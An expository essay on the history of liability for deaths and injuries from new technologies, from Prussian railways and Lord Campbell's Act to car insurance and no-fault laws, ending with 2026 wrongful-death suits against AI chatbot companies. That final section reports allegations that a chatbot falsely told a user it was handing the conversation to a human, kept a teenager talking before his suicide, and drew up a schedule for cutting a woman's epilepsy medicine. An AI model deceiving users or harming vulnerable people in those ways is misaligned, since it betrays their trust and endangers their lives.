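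In *Fielder v. Davison* (1913), the Georgia Supreme Court confirmed that cars did not belong in the same legal class as dynamite and gunpowder. Nearly every other state agreed, but a 1920 Florida decision held the opposite and made the owner liable.

Judges found other ways to hold the car's owner liable. *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation*, which Richard Nixon wrote as a law student in 1936, describes how they stretched the rules on employers' liability. An owner had to pay for a chauffeur's carelessness because the chauffeur was his employee. Under the family-purpose doctrine, some courts treated a son who borrowed the car for the evening as if he were his father's employee too. They reasoned that a man who bought a car for his family's enjoyment had made their recreation his business, so a son out driving for fun was doing his father's work.

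New York's highest court rejected this doctrine in 1917, observing that nobody thought a man who let his family use his golf clubs had gone into the business of providing golf. The Tennessee court accepted it in 1918 and said openly that justice between the parties mattered more than "some esoteric theory" of agency. Courts that accepted the doctrine applied it to a wife whose husband drove her car and to a priest whose housekeeper drove his.

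By Nixon's count, six states, including New York and California, went further and made owners liable by statute for anyone who drove with their consent. In only one of them had the courts already adopted the family-purpose doctrine. Nixon concluded that legislators felt less need to act where judges had already created a partial remedy. Six states are too few to prove this, but it is plausible that leaving reform to the courts makes legislatures less likely to act.

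Between 1927 and 1936, seventeen states passed guest statutes, which generally barred passengers who rode free from recovering damages for a driver's ordinary carelessness. Supporters argued that the law should not punish hospitality. Insurers suspected collusion, because an insured driver lost little by admitting fault and his friend gained a payment.

If the mason in the earlier examples had died while a friend was giving him a lift, his family would typically have had to prove gross negligence or recklessness. The statutes generally covered deaths as well, even though collusion is less likely when the passenger is dead.

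### Two laws of 1925

In 1919 the Massachusetts legislature asked two state officials to study insurance for car accidents. They recommended compulsory liability insurance. They also considered payments regardless of fault, modeled on workers' compensation, and called the idea "an interesting possibility, but no more than that". According to Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts*, a second commission preferred to give the victim a legal claim on the car itself. The claim would have been rather like a deodand payable to the victim, and could have been worth very little if the car was old and damaged.

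The legislature chose compulsory insurance in 1925, and the law took effect on 1 January 1927. Nobody could register a car without a certificate of insurance covering at least $5,000 for one person's death or injury and $10,000 per accident. If the policyholder had lied to get the policy or broken its terms, the insurer still had to pay the victim and could then try to recover the money from the policyholder. British victims got comparable protection only with the reforms of 1934 and 1946.

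The same year, Connecticut instead let its motor vehicle commissioner demand proof of ability to pay, usually an insurance policy, from drivers convicted of serious offences. *A Practical Automobile Insurance Plan*, a newspaper article of the period, lists racing and driving without the owner's permission among these offences. Supporters of such financial-responsibility laws expected bad drivers to identify themselves over time. *Motor Vehicle Safety-Responsibility Legislation*, a paper for insurance actuaries, describes this as a more or less automatic process of selection.

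The difference mattered most to a driver's first victim. Suppose a careless motorcyclist with no savings and a clean record kills the mason, which costs the family about $2,900. In Massachusetts, his insurer pays the whole sum. In Connecticut, he may be uninsured, and then the family gets almost nothing. The state can then require him to buy insurance, but it will cover only people he hits later.

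Critics called these "first-bite" laws. Timm (1968), in *A Survey of Financial Responsibility Laws and Compensation of Traffic Victims*, explains a further weakness. The state often did not learn that a driver could not pay until a victim won a judgment and failed to collect it. But victims rarely sued drivers who had no money, so these drivers could escape the law that was aimed at them.

New Hampshire improved the model in 1937 by requiring drivers to provide security for an accident that had already happened. A driver who could not provide it lost his licence, which encouraged people to insure beforehand but did not help the victims of drivers who had not.

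### Why other states held back

Insurance companies were the strongest opponents of compulsory insurance. Shippen Lewis, a Philadelphia lawyer who favoured the compensation plan, thought in *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan* (1936) that their main fear was state insurance. If everyone had to buy a policy, voters might soon ask the government to sell policies without profit. Timm reports that insurers vigorously promoted financial-responsibility laws to prevent compulsory insurance laws. Eighteen states had a financial-responsibility law by 1932, and every state had one by 1968.

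Events in Massachusetts strengthened the companies' resistance. The state's insurance commissioner set the premiums, and motorists had far more votes than insurers. One commissioner, Wesley Monk, resigned when the governor demanded rates lower than he thought correct. Between 1927 and 1935, claims cost insurers $16.2 million (13 per cent) more than the rates allowed for. Britain avoided this dispute by letting the companies set premiums.

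Opponents also said that compulsory insurance encouraged fraud and careless driving, and the evidence on claims gave them some support. Blanchard found that between 1927 and 1933 the number of claims per insured car rose by 39 per cent in Massachusetts, while it fell by 12.5 per cent for the main group of insurers elsewhere. He could not tell how much of the rise came from fraud and how much from victims knowing that every car was insured. But the average claim became smaller, so the cost of claims per car rose only slightly faster than in the rest of the country.

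Blanchard concluded that the law had neither raised nor lowered the number of fatal accidents. From 1926 to 1935, road deaths relative to petrol consumption fell by 32 per cent in Massachusetts and by 25 per cent in the other New England states, so most of the fall in Massachusetts must have had other causes.

The safety argument nevertheless gave legislators a reason to choose an alternative to compulsory insurance. *Financial Responsibility of Automobile Drivers*, another actuarial paper, reports that in 1924 a national safety conference organised by Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, rejected compulsory insurance as a safety measure and instead recommended licences that the state could suspend or revoke. Licensing might prevent some deaths, but it could not compensate bereaved families.

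Voluntary insurance spread in the meantime, which made the problem look less urgent. About 27 per cent of American vehicles had liability cover in 1929, and around 85 per cent had it by the 1960s. But with 94 million vehicles on the road in 1966, the remaining 15 per cent came to about 14 million uninsured vehicles. Gifford counts 49 states with compulsory insurance by 2018.

### The Columbia study of 1932

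The best evidence on what victims actually received came from a committee of lawyers and judges at Columbia University, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Lewis directed its research. Dougherty, in *Report of the Committee to Study Compensation for Automobile Accidents*, describes a study of 8,800 accidents in places that included New York, San Francisco, Boston and Muncie, Indiana. Investigators took cases from public records and asked what each victim had lost and what anyone had paid. The table gives the results that Lewis quotes:

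| Result of accident | Received something, driver insured | Received something, driver uninsured | Losses covered, driver insured | Losses covered, driver uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% | 27% | 69% | 11% |
| Permanent disability | 96% | 21% | 63% | 5% |
| Death | 88% | 17% | 77% | 7% |

In fatal cases, "losses" meant only medical and funeral bills, so a family in the 77 per cent might still have had nothing to replace a father's wages. Insurers paid an average of $1,400 in 165 fatal cases, where the bills averaged $570. Uninsured motorists paid an average of $80 in 129 fatal cases, where the bills averaged about $600.

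The comparison is imperfect because motorists with property to protect were more likely to insure, and some uninsured drivers would have paid little because they were not at fault. But the gap is much too large for differences in fault to explain, and it appeared in every place the committee studied.

Insured victims had problems too. The committee found that people with small claims often received more than they had lost, while people with permanent injuries usually received less. Half of the claims for death or permanent disability took more than six months to settle, and a third took more than a year.

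The committee proposed to replace lawsuits over injury and death with something close to workers' compensation. Every owner would have to insure, and the insurer would pay fixed benefits for any injury the car caused, whoever was to blame. If two cars collided, each insurer would pay for the passengers in the car it insured and for the driver of the other car. A driver who hit a lamp post would receive nothing, because the committee feared fraud and thought states could not constitutionally make people buy insurance against their own injuries. An administrative board would decide disputes, and victims could no longer sue an insured owner for full damages.

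The committee estimated that if benefits were as generous as New York's for injured workers, premiums would be at most 61 per cent above those in Massachusetts, so a motorist paying $50 would pay up to about $80. With the lower Massachusetts benefits, premiums would be slightly below their existing level.

P. Tecumseh Sherman, a lawyer for the insurers' trade association, set out their case in *Grounds for Opposing the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*. He argued that compulsory insurance alone could nearly double claim costs in cities, and that the extra 61 per cent would be added to that increase. Blanchard's figures show no doubling in Massachusetts, but they start in the law's first year, so they could miss an immediate jump.

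Sherman's stronger objection was that people could claim even when they were at fault. A drunk driver who ran into a careful motorist could claim from the motorist's insurer, and so could a robber who ran into traffic while escaping. He also thought the comparison with workers' compensation was poor. An employer paid only his own workers, for injuries on the job, and could check what they earned and when they returned to work, whereas a motorist would be paying strangers. Nobody had a good formula for compensating injured housewives, children or retired people, and the family of a successful businessman might get less than a fifth of its loss.

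Lewis answered that rich people could buy accident insurance cheaply, and that few victims collected large awards in practice. He also pointed out that insurers in Massachusetts already paid most claims with little regard to fault. The committee studied 1,749 cases in Boston and Worcester where the driver was insured, and the insurer paid nothing in only 139 of them, or 8 per cent.

That figure helps explain why no state adopted the plan. Workers had gained a great deal from no-fault compensation because the fellow-servant rule had defeated so many of their claims. Victims of insured drivers already had a good chance of receiving something. The most obvious injustice was therefore to victims of uninsured drivers, and compulsory insurance could remedy most of it without abolishing negligence liability. To go further, legislators would have had to overcome insurers' opposition and constitutional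 doubts, and nobody could predict what the reform would cost. The *Foreword* (1936) to a law journal's issue on the subject called the plan "as yet untried".

### Keeton, O'Connell and no-fault insurance

The law professors Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell revived the idea in 1965 with a plan called Basic Protection. Its main change was that a driver would claim for medical bills and lost wages from his own car insurer, which would also cover his passengers and any pedestrian he hit. Nobody would need to prove negligence to receive these basic payments. In return, people with minor injuries would give up damages for pain, while those with serious injuries could still sue.

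The plan was less drastic than Columbia's because it kept lawsuits for the largest losses. Actuaries estimated in *Basic Plan Costs* that it would cost 76 to 89 per cent as much as existing injury cover with the same limits. By then motorists had reasons to want change. At a U.S. Senate hearing on a federal study of car accident compensation, the chairman, Warren Magnuson, spoke of soaring premiums, cancelled policies and years of litigation.

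Massachusetts passed the first American no-fault law in 1970, fifty years after its officials dismissed the idea. Insurers paid up to $2,000 for medical bills and lost earnings. An injured person could sue for pain only if the medical bills exceeded $500 or the injury was on a list of serious injuries. Death was on that list, so bereaved families kept their right to sue.

More than two dozen states had some form of no-fault insurance by 1976, though some had added no-fault benefits without restricting lawsuits. No other state has adopted no-fault insurance since, and several have repealed their laws.

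The main reason for the retreat was cost. Gifford cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that found premiums were higher than the plan's supporters had promised, chiefly because victims in no-fault states claimed for more medical care. The limits on lawsuits, which were meant to keep small claims out of court, probably contributed by giving people a reason to make their claims larger. Suppose a patient with a sore neck has $450 in medical bills and cannot sue until they pass $500. One more visit costing $60 would let him claim perhaps $1,500 for pain.

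The laws achieved part of their purpose, since more victims received compensation and received it sooner. This accounted for some of the extra cost, but voters who had been promised cheaper insurance had reason to feel misled.

### Settlement by rule of thumb

The states that kept negligence had meanwhile moved towards no-fault in practice. Gifford draws on the sociologist H. Laurence Ross's 1970 study of insurance adjusters, the employees who settle claims. Adjusters had to close many files quickly and could seldom reconstruct an accident. They usually asked whether anyone had broken a traffic rule, rather than whether a driver had taken reasonable care. Ross found that a claimant with provable losses recovered something in the large majority of cases, and at least the medical bills in virtually all cases.

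Adjusters also valued injuries by formula, often at three times the medical expenses. A person with $400 in bills might receive $1,200, even if a court would have found the other driver blameless. Some law firms later built their business on this system, taking many clients with little checking and settling weak claims in batches with strong ones.

Trials had long been rare. In 1930 fewer than 3 per cent of the liability claims paid by Travelers, a large insurer, had gone to a verdict. But adjusters still bargained over what a jury might do, so the negligence rule continued to affect the amount paid, especially in serious cases.

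The formula also worked badly for deaths. A man who died at the roadside might leave almost no medical bills, and three times that amount would not support his children. His family had to prove its financial loss under the death statute, and in practice the driver's insurance policy often capped what it could collect. Under the minimum cover in Massachusetts in 1927, the cap was $5,000, the same limit that New York legislators had set in 1849 on damages for a death.

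## What drove the changes, and how long they took

Prussia wrote liability rules for railways three years after the first German train ran. Congress took 78 years to give American railroad workers a law that survived a challenge in the Supreme Court. The table lists these two laws and six other changes, counting the first American death statutes as one change.

| Change | Public use began | Statute | Gap in years | Trigger | Opposition | What changed |
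|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian railways | 1835 | 1838 | 3 | State licences for private railways | A ministry preferred a milder rule | Fault standard: strict liability |
| American death statutes | 1830 | 1840 (Massachusetts), 1847 (New York) | 10 and 17 | Deaths in transport | Little on record, beyond worry about transport costs | Who may sue, or receive a fine; amount: limits on both |
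| Lord Campbell's Act, Britain | 1830 | 1846 | 16 | Railway deaths and the failure of the deodand | Railway shareholders, by Campbell's account | Who may sue |
| Workmen's Compensation Act, Britain | 1830 | 1897 | 67 | Union campaign against the fellow-servant rule | Employers, over the terms | Fault standard: no-fault; amount: fixed scale |
| Federal Employers' Liability Act, United States | 1830 | 1908 | 78 | Workers' deaths, and the Supreme Court's rejection of the 1906 Act | Railroads, in court | Who may sue: workers' families; fault standard: negligence, without the fellow-servant rule |
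| German Motor Vehicle Act | 1886 | 1909 | 23 | Complaints about reckless driving | Unclear; motorists gained a cap and a defence | Fault standard: strict liability; amount: caps |
| Compulsory insurance, Massachusetts | 1896 | 1925 | 29 | Drivers who could not pay | Insurers | Ability to pay |
| Road Traffic Act, Britain | 1896 | 1930 | 34 | Drivers who could not pay, and rising deaths | Insurers and motorists, at first | Ability to pay |

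### Where to start the clock

Each gap is counted from the year the machine came into public use in that country, and the choice of year is partly a matter of judgement. For British railways the table uses 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. Counting from the Stockton and Darlington line, which Brüggemeier notes opened in 1825, would add five years to both British railway gaps. Prussia's own first line opened only four days before its Act, so the Prussian gap could be zero.

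The choice of starting date matters most for cars, which were rare for years after they first appeared. Gifford cites research showing that Americans still largely saw the car as a luxury in 1919, yet half of households owned one by the end of the 1920s. Counting from 1919 cuts the Massachusetts gap from 29 years to six, and counting from 1907, the year of Germany's first official tally of vehicles, cuts the German gap from 23 years to two. Britain has no such clear turning point, since London's road deaths rose more than tenfold between 1904 and 1930.

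Railway work was dangerous from the start, so workers waited a long time for reform by any measure. Even counting from the court decisions that barred their claims, in Massachusetts in 1842 and in England in 1850, the waits were 66 and 47 years.

Most of the delay usually came before anyone had made a proposal. British families got the right to claim compensation sixteen months after Lord Lyttelton moved his bill. Germany took three years from its 1906 draft, Britain five from Earl Russell's insurance bill, and Massachusetts six from its 1919 inquiry. Workers were again the exception, as their supporters in Parliament introduced several unsuccessful bills during the 1870s.

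### Disasters

Malone's explanation, that lawmakers acted when a vivid misfortune caught their attention, works best for narrow laws. In 1327 Parliament gave a right to sue to the executors of people who had died in one feud, between the Mortimer and Despenser factions, and three years later it extended the right to all executors. Maine's first railway death law, in 1848, covered only passengers who died when a boiler exploded on a train or steamboat. Malone suspects legislators were thinking of races between rival crews.

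The clearest British example concerns reservoirs. A dam at Holmfirth in Yorkshire collapsed in 1852, killing 78 people. According to Oliphant, Parliament then refused to authorise new reservoirs unless the builder accepted a duty to compensate the victims of any breach. Later proposals to put this duty into the general law lapsed in 1867, a year after an appeal court adopted strict liability in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Judges had dealt with much of the problem, and Parliament lost interest. Richard Nixon noticed something similar in his 1936 study of car owners' liability.

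Of the laws in the table, Lord Campbell's Act fits the explanation moderately well, since Sonning Cutting and the other crashes of the early 1840s made railway deaths a public subject. But Sonning came more than three years before Lyttelton's bill. Prussia does not fit at all, because it had no railway disaster to react to. The Road Traffic Act does not fit either, because it followed thousands of separate road deaths each year and no single crash prompted it.

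### Gifford's four factors

Gifford instead models how a new technology changes injury and compensation, using four factors: how often the technology injures people, how severely, how hard claims are to prove, and how useful the technology is to society. The total cost to industry is the number of successful claims multiplied by the average payment. When claims are hard to prove, fewer succeed and industry pays less, but victims have a strong argument for abolishing the need to prove fault. If the technology is useful, lawmakers have a reason to keep it.

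An invented example shows how these factors can produce a bargain. In an industry with 1,000 injured workers a year, 100 can prove negligence and receive £300 each, which costs employers £30,000. If the law drops the fault requirement but leaves damages to juries, perhaps 800 workers collect, and the cost rises to £240,000. If it also replaces jury awards with a fixed scale averaging £60, the cost is £48,000. Employers then pay more than they did at first, but only a fifth of the £240,000 they might have feared.

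American employers made a similar calculation. Gifford reports that many supported workers' compensation because they expected the fellow-servant rule to collapse, which would have exposed them to full jury awards. Forty-three states adopted compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. The British Act of 1897 fits the model for the same reasons.

The Federal Employers' Liability Act fits Gifford's model badly, since Congress kept negligence for equally dangerous work. The model fits even less well outside the United States, though Gifford set out to explain only that country. The first German railway used an English locomotive, so the two countries had much the same machine, with similar risks and uses. Yet Prussia chose strict liability, while English passengers had to prove negligence. Germany and England divided in the same way over cars in 1909.

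Gifford also accepts that more injuries, or worse ones, can push the law in either direction, because they increase both sympathy for victims and the cost to useful industries. This makes it easy to fit the model to a legal change afterwards, but hard to predict what the change will be or when it will come.

Accident numbers are also a poor guide to the number of lawsuits. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, American courts did not let the parties to a case, or their spouses, testify in it. States began to repeal the rule in 1848, and 31 had done so by the 1880s. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, whom Gifford cites, argue that the rule delayed the great rise in injury claims until a decade or two after railways and streetcars had spread. Gifford replies that the growing number of severe injuries probably helped to end the rule. Both may be right, but either way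 a dangerous machine could be in use for years before courts and legislators saw much of the harm as lawsuits.

### Did the courts subsidise industry?

The historians Morton Horwitz and Lawrence Friedman give the best-known account of why American accident law favoured companies. In Gifford's summary, they argue that early American law generally made people pay for harm they caused, whether or not they had been careless. By the 1870s an injured person had to prove negligence, and a worker also had to get past the fellow-servant rule. Victims who could not do so bore losses that would otherwise have fallen on the railroads, and in effect helped to pay for building them.

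Horwitz thought that subsidizing railroads through changes in legal doctrine was politically easier than giving them cash because it attracted less notice. States had openly supported canals, but cash for railroads would have meant higher taxes and a public quarrel over who should pay them. Friedman doubted that judges consciously set out to help the railroads. He thought they shared the enthusiasm of farmers and merchants who wanted a railroad to carry their goods to market.

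Gary Schwartz, a law professor, tested the argument by reading decisions from New Hampshire and California. He found that parts of negligence law dated from before 1830 and that judges were reluctant to accept profit as an excuse for risk. The judges often let plaintiffs win against railroads and factories. Gifford objects that Schwartz left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, where much of the country's industry was. The objection is fair, but it does not show that judges in those states meant to subsidise anyone.

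Their motives may well have been mixed. In 1853 the Tennessee Supreme Court wrote that it wanted both "the most perfect safety" for railroad passengers and rules that would not deter people from investing in railroads.

The fellow-servant rule is the strongest evidence for the subsidy argument, because it relieved companies of most claims by their own workers. The American damages caps also fit, though legislatures enacted those openly. The bar on death claims fits less well, because Lord Ellenborough announced it in a stagecoach case 22 years before the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. English judges also upheld damages of at least £12,000 for the Pym family against a railway, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to subsidise railways.

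Texas law came to do roughly the opposite of what the argument predicts. The state's death statute of 1860 made railroads and other carriers liable for their employees' gross negligence, and from 1887 for ordinary negligence. Malone explains that the statute mentioned employees only in the part about carriers. In 1887 the state's highest court concluded that other employers were not liable for deaths caused by their employees' carelessness. When a druggist's clerk carelessly sold poison to a parent and the child died, the druggist owed the family nothing, although a railroad would have had to pay for a death caused by a careless engine driver. The legislature did not effectively close this gap until 1921.

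### Organised interests, insurance and the vote

Pressure groups explain the terms of these laws better than their dates. Unions and employers both influenced the British Act of 1897. Lord Campbell's Act is harder to explain this way, because the railway companies had money, lawyers and friends in Parliament, while the widows of future accident victims could not organise, since nobody knew who they would be. The companies still lost, and they failed again when they campaigned for a general cap on compensation in the 1860s.

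Insurance mainly helps explain the later laws. Massachusetts and Britain could hardly have required motorists to insure if no companies had sold policies. But insurance cannot have prompted the early death statutes. According to Gifford, American companies first sold liability insurance in the 1880s, and before then lawyers thought it contrary to public policy, because people insured against their own negligence might take less care. In Germany, strict liability for railways came before the liability insurance business and helped to create it.

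Wider voting rights are a good explanation only for the British workers' laws, though no-fault compensation came thirty years after the voting reform of 1867. Prussia had no elected national parliament when it passed its Act in 1838, so voting rights cannot explain that law. In the United States, most white men could already vote when the Massachusetts court adopted the fellow-servant rule in 1842, and Congress did not abolish the rule for interstate railroad workers until the next century.

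Of these explanations, the combination of organised interests and existing law probably accounts for most of the table. Deaths created the demand for a statute, but its form depended on what the courts already allowed and who took part in the bargaining. None of the explanations, including this one, predicts the year of any statute.

### The right to sue, then fault, then money

Britain changed its law in stages. It gave families the right to sue in 1846, removed the need to prove fault for many workers in 1897, and required motorists to carry insurance in 1930. It has never removed the fault requirement for ordinary car accidents. American states also began with the right to sue, and most made insurance compulsory much later.

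This order makes sense. Letting a family sue a careless defendant is easy to defend, because leaving it with no claim is obviously unjust. Strict liability is harder to pass because it also makes careful people pay. Defendants' ability to pay becomes an issue only when plaintiffs start winning against people with no money, as they did against motorists. So compulsory insurance may have come last simply because cars came after trains.

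The order also did not hold everywhere. German law had no equivalent of Ellenborough's ruling, so legislators had no bar on death claims to remove, and Prussia began by changing the fault standard. Massachusetts reversed the last two steps, requiring car insurance in 1925 and adopting no-fault payments only in 1970.

A legislature can take the steps together, as Germany did for aircraft in 1922, fourteen years after the start of the age of the aeroplane, which Brüggemeier dates to 1908. German lawmakers had already worked through the same questions for railways and cars, and could reuse the answers.

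### First designs that lasted

Many details of the early statutes survived for generations. New York still limits families to pecuniary loss under wording from 1847. Connecticut capped compensation for railroad deaths at $5,000 in 1853. According to Malone, the legislature replaced the railroad law in 1877 with a general rule on deaths from negligence but kept the cap. The legislature then raised the cap in three stages to $20,000 and abolished it only in 1951, 98 years after introducing it.

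Judges sometimes preserved a rule that legislators had apparently removed. Michigan's 1855 law on railroad deaths limited compensation to "pecuniary injuries", up to $5,000. In 1873 the legislature deleted both the cap and the reference to pecuniary injuries. A father who had not depended on his adult son then sued a railroad over the son's death, arguing that the jury could now award whatever it thought fair. In 1889 the state's highest court rejected his argument because it did not believe the legislature had meant to treat railroads differently from other defendants, who were still liable only for financial loss.

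Legislatures also copied old designs into new laws. Congress modelled the death clause of its 1908 Act on Lord Campbell's Act, and many states then copied the federal clause for railroad workers whom the 1908 Act did not cover. These states could have relied on their own death statutes instead, and Malone finds that only Ohio and Wisconsin made the two sets of rules agree. New Mexico put a version of the federal clause into its constitution in 1911. There, the family of a railroad worker killed by a fellow employee's carelessness could recover its loss without limit, while the family of a passenger killed on the same train received a fixed $5,000.

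Other first designs did not last. North Carolina and Arizona each replaced their first statute after fourteen years with something like Lord Campbell's Act. North Carolina's dated from 1854, and Arizona had copied its own from Texas in 1887. Laws that led to absurd results in court seem to have been easier to get rid of than caps and short lists of eligible relatives, which hurt a small number of families each year, most of whom had no reason to think about the law until someone died.

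### The limits of eight cases

Eight cases are too few to measure how much any one cause mattered, and they are not independent. New York copied the English Act and Congress borrowed from it. Brüggemeier shows that Prussia's railway rule influenced Austria and Switzerland as well as the German Empire, whose lawmakers later extended strict liability to cars. The laws may therefore be similar only because lawmakers borrowed from each other.

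The table also includes only laws that passed. Parliament rejected the railways' bill for a general cap in 1863, and Lord Danesfort's three bills for strict liability on the roads all failed. No American state adopted the Columbia compensation plan. If the table covered all proposals, the typical wait would look much longer, because proposals like these never became law.

Some dangerous machines never got a statute of this kind. Gifford reports that accidents, many of them boiler explosions, had destroyed 520 steamboats on American rivers by 1850. Germany has never extended its strict liability for technical risks to steamships. The official explanation, given when it legislated for railways in 1871, was that shipowners were already liable for the wrongs of their crews.

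## Liability for deaths and injuries caused by AI in December 2026

American families who blame a chatbot for a death sue under wrongful-death statutes that descend from the laws of the 1840s. Most also claim that the chatbot was a defective product, because product-liability law can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. From 9 December 2026, national laws in the European Union must treat software as a product. Britain has a special rule for self-driving vehicles but no comparable rule for other AI.

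### The suits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. That autumn his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which she said had knowingly helped to build the service. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), she said hers was the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide.

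Florida's death statute lets parents recover for their own mental pain when their child dies. Under New York's rule, Garcia could have recovered very little for her son's death.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 she declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let nearly all the claims proceed, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from Garcia's side. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Failing to check users' ages is clearly a matter of design. Building a chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking is harder to classify, because the chatbot does so through words.

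Garcia still had to prove that the design was defective and had caused her son's death. Before she could do so, Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including hers. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were secret and the filings contained no admission of liability. Conway's ruling may persuade other judges, but it does not bind them, and no appeal court reviewed it because the case settled.

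### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. California, unlike Florida, does not compensate parents for their grief, but they can be compensated for the loss of a child's love and company.

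OpenAI's defence is mainly about causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Strict liability would not remove this obstacle, since a family must still show that the defect helped cause the death. Judges once commonly held that a suicide was the victim's own act and broke the causal link to the defendant's conduct. They now make many exceptions, and a jury can find that a death had several causes and divide the blame.

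Zane Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT told him it was passing the conversation to a human when it was not, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). This allegation may be easier to prove because the company's records should show whether that happened, though not whether a real person would have saved him.

A San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI in February, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One judge now handles their common questions, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family's 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died in April. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habibs, also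 filed suits in October for two survivors, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic.

In other cases the person who died had not been using the chatbot. Families bereaved or injured by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia's own death statute largely limits families to compensation for financial loss, so the judge's choice of which place's law to apply may matter a good deal.

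American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. California made an exception in 1976 for a psychotherapist whose patient threatened an identifiable woman, and lawyers now argue over whether an AI company that reads a threat has a similar duty. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it will be harder for the company to argue that it could not have known if the families can prove that it had flagged the shooter's account.

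In April another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he was deciding whether similar state cases would resolve every claim, and he did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

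OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product-liability law. The families could still sue for negligence, as patients can sue a careless surgeon, but they would lose rules that make their case easier to prove. Futurism's article on the Garcia ruling is wrong to say that services escape negligence claims as well.

California courts treat a product's design as defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, reports that the Raines rely on this test. A plaintiff can also argue that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In a negligence case, the burden of proof would stay with the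 family.

Two older lines of American cases differ on whether published information is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten what they picked, and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book were not a product. But courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass.

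A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it discusses philosophy and the chart when it gives instructions for someone to follow. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit from October 2026 over alleged instructions of this kind. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Courts have also yet to settle whether section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what other people post, covers text that a company's own model generates.

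### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits were one cause, but perhaps not the main one. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it owed more than $50 million.

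The company chose Chapter 11, which lets a business keep running while a court supervises a rescue or sale. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's intellectual property, which set the minimum bid for an auction. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to the court's approval.

The filing automatically stops lawsuits against the company. Each family must instead register a claim with the bankruptcy court, but federal law sends the trial of a disputed death claim to an ordinary district court. Lenders with security over the company's assets collect first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy. Everyone else, including a family with an unpaid settlement, shares what is left in proportion to what they are owed. The buyer usually takes the assets free of old claims.

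Suppose the sale leaves $28 million after costs, creditors are owed $50 million, and families claim another $20 million. With no secured lenders, everyone gets 40 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $2 million claim receives $800,000. If secured lenders hold $20 million of the debt, they are paid first, which leaves $8 million for the other $50 million, and the same family receives $320,000. Pedestrians injured by insolvent motorists in the 1920s also could not collect in full.

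Families can normally still pursue defendants who are not bankrupt, which is why it mattered that Conway kept Google in Garcia's case. They may also be able to collect from the bankrupt company's insurers.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the state attorneys general who wrote to the court on 14 October reserved the right to object to a sale that ignored child safety and privacy. They did not ask for money for families. The company has since said that the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but a family that is still suing will need someone to preserve the child's conversations, which are its main evidence.

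### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces one from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Free and open-source software developed outside any business is exempt. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but leaves it to national law whether relatives can recover for grief.

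This liability is narrower than Prussia's railway rule of 1838, because the claimant must also prove that the product was defective. With AI, the company holds most of the evidence needed to prove this. Two sets of rules address this problem.

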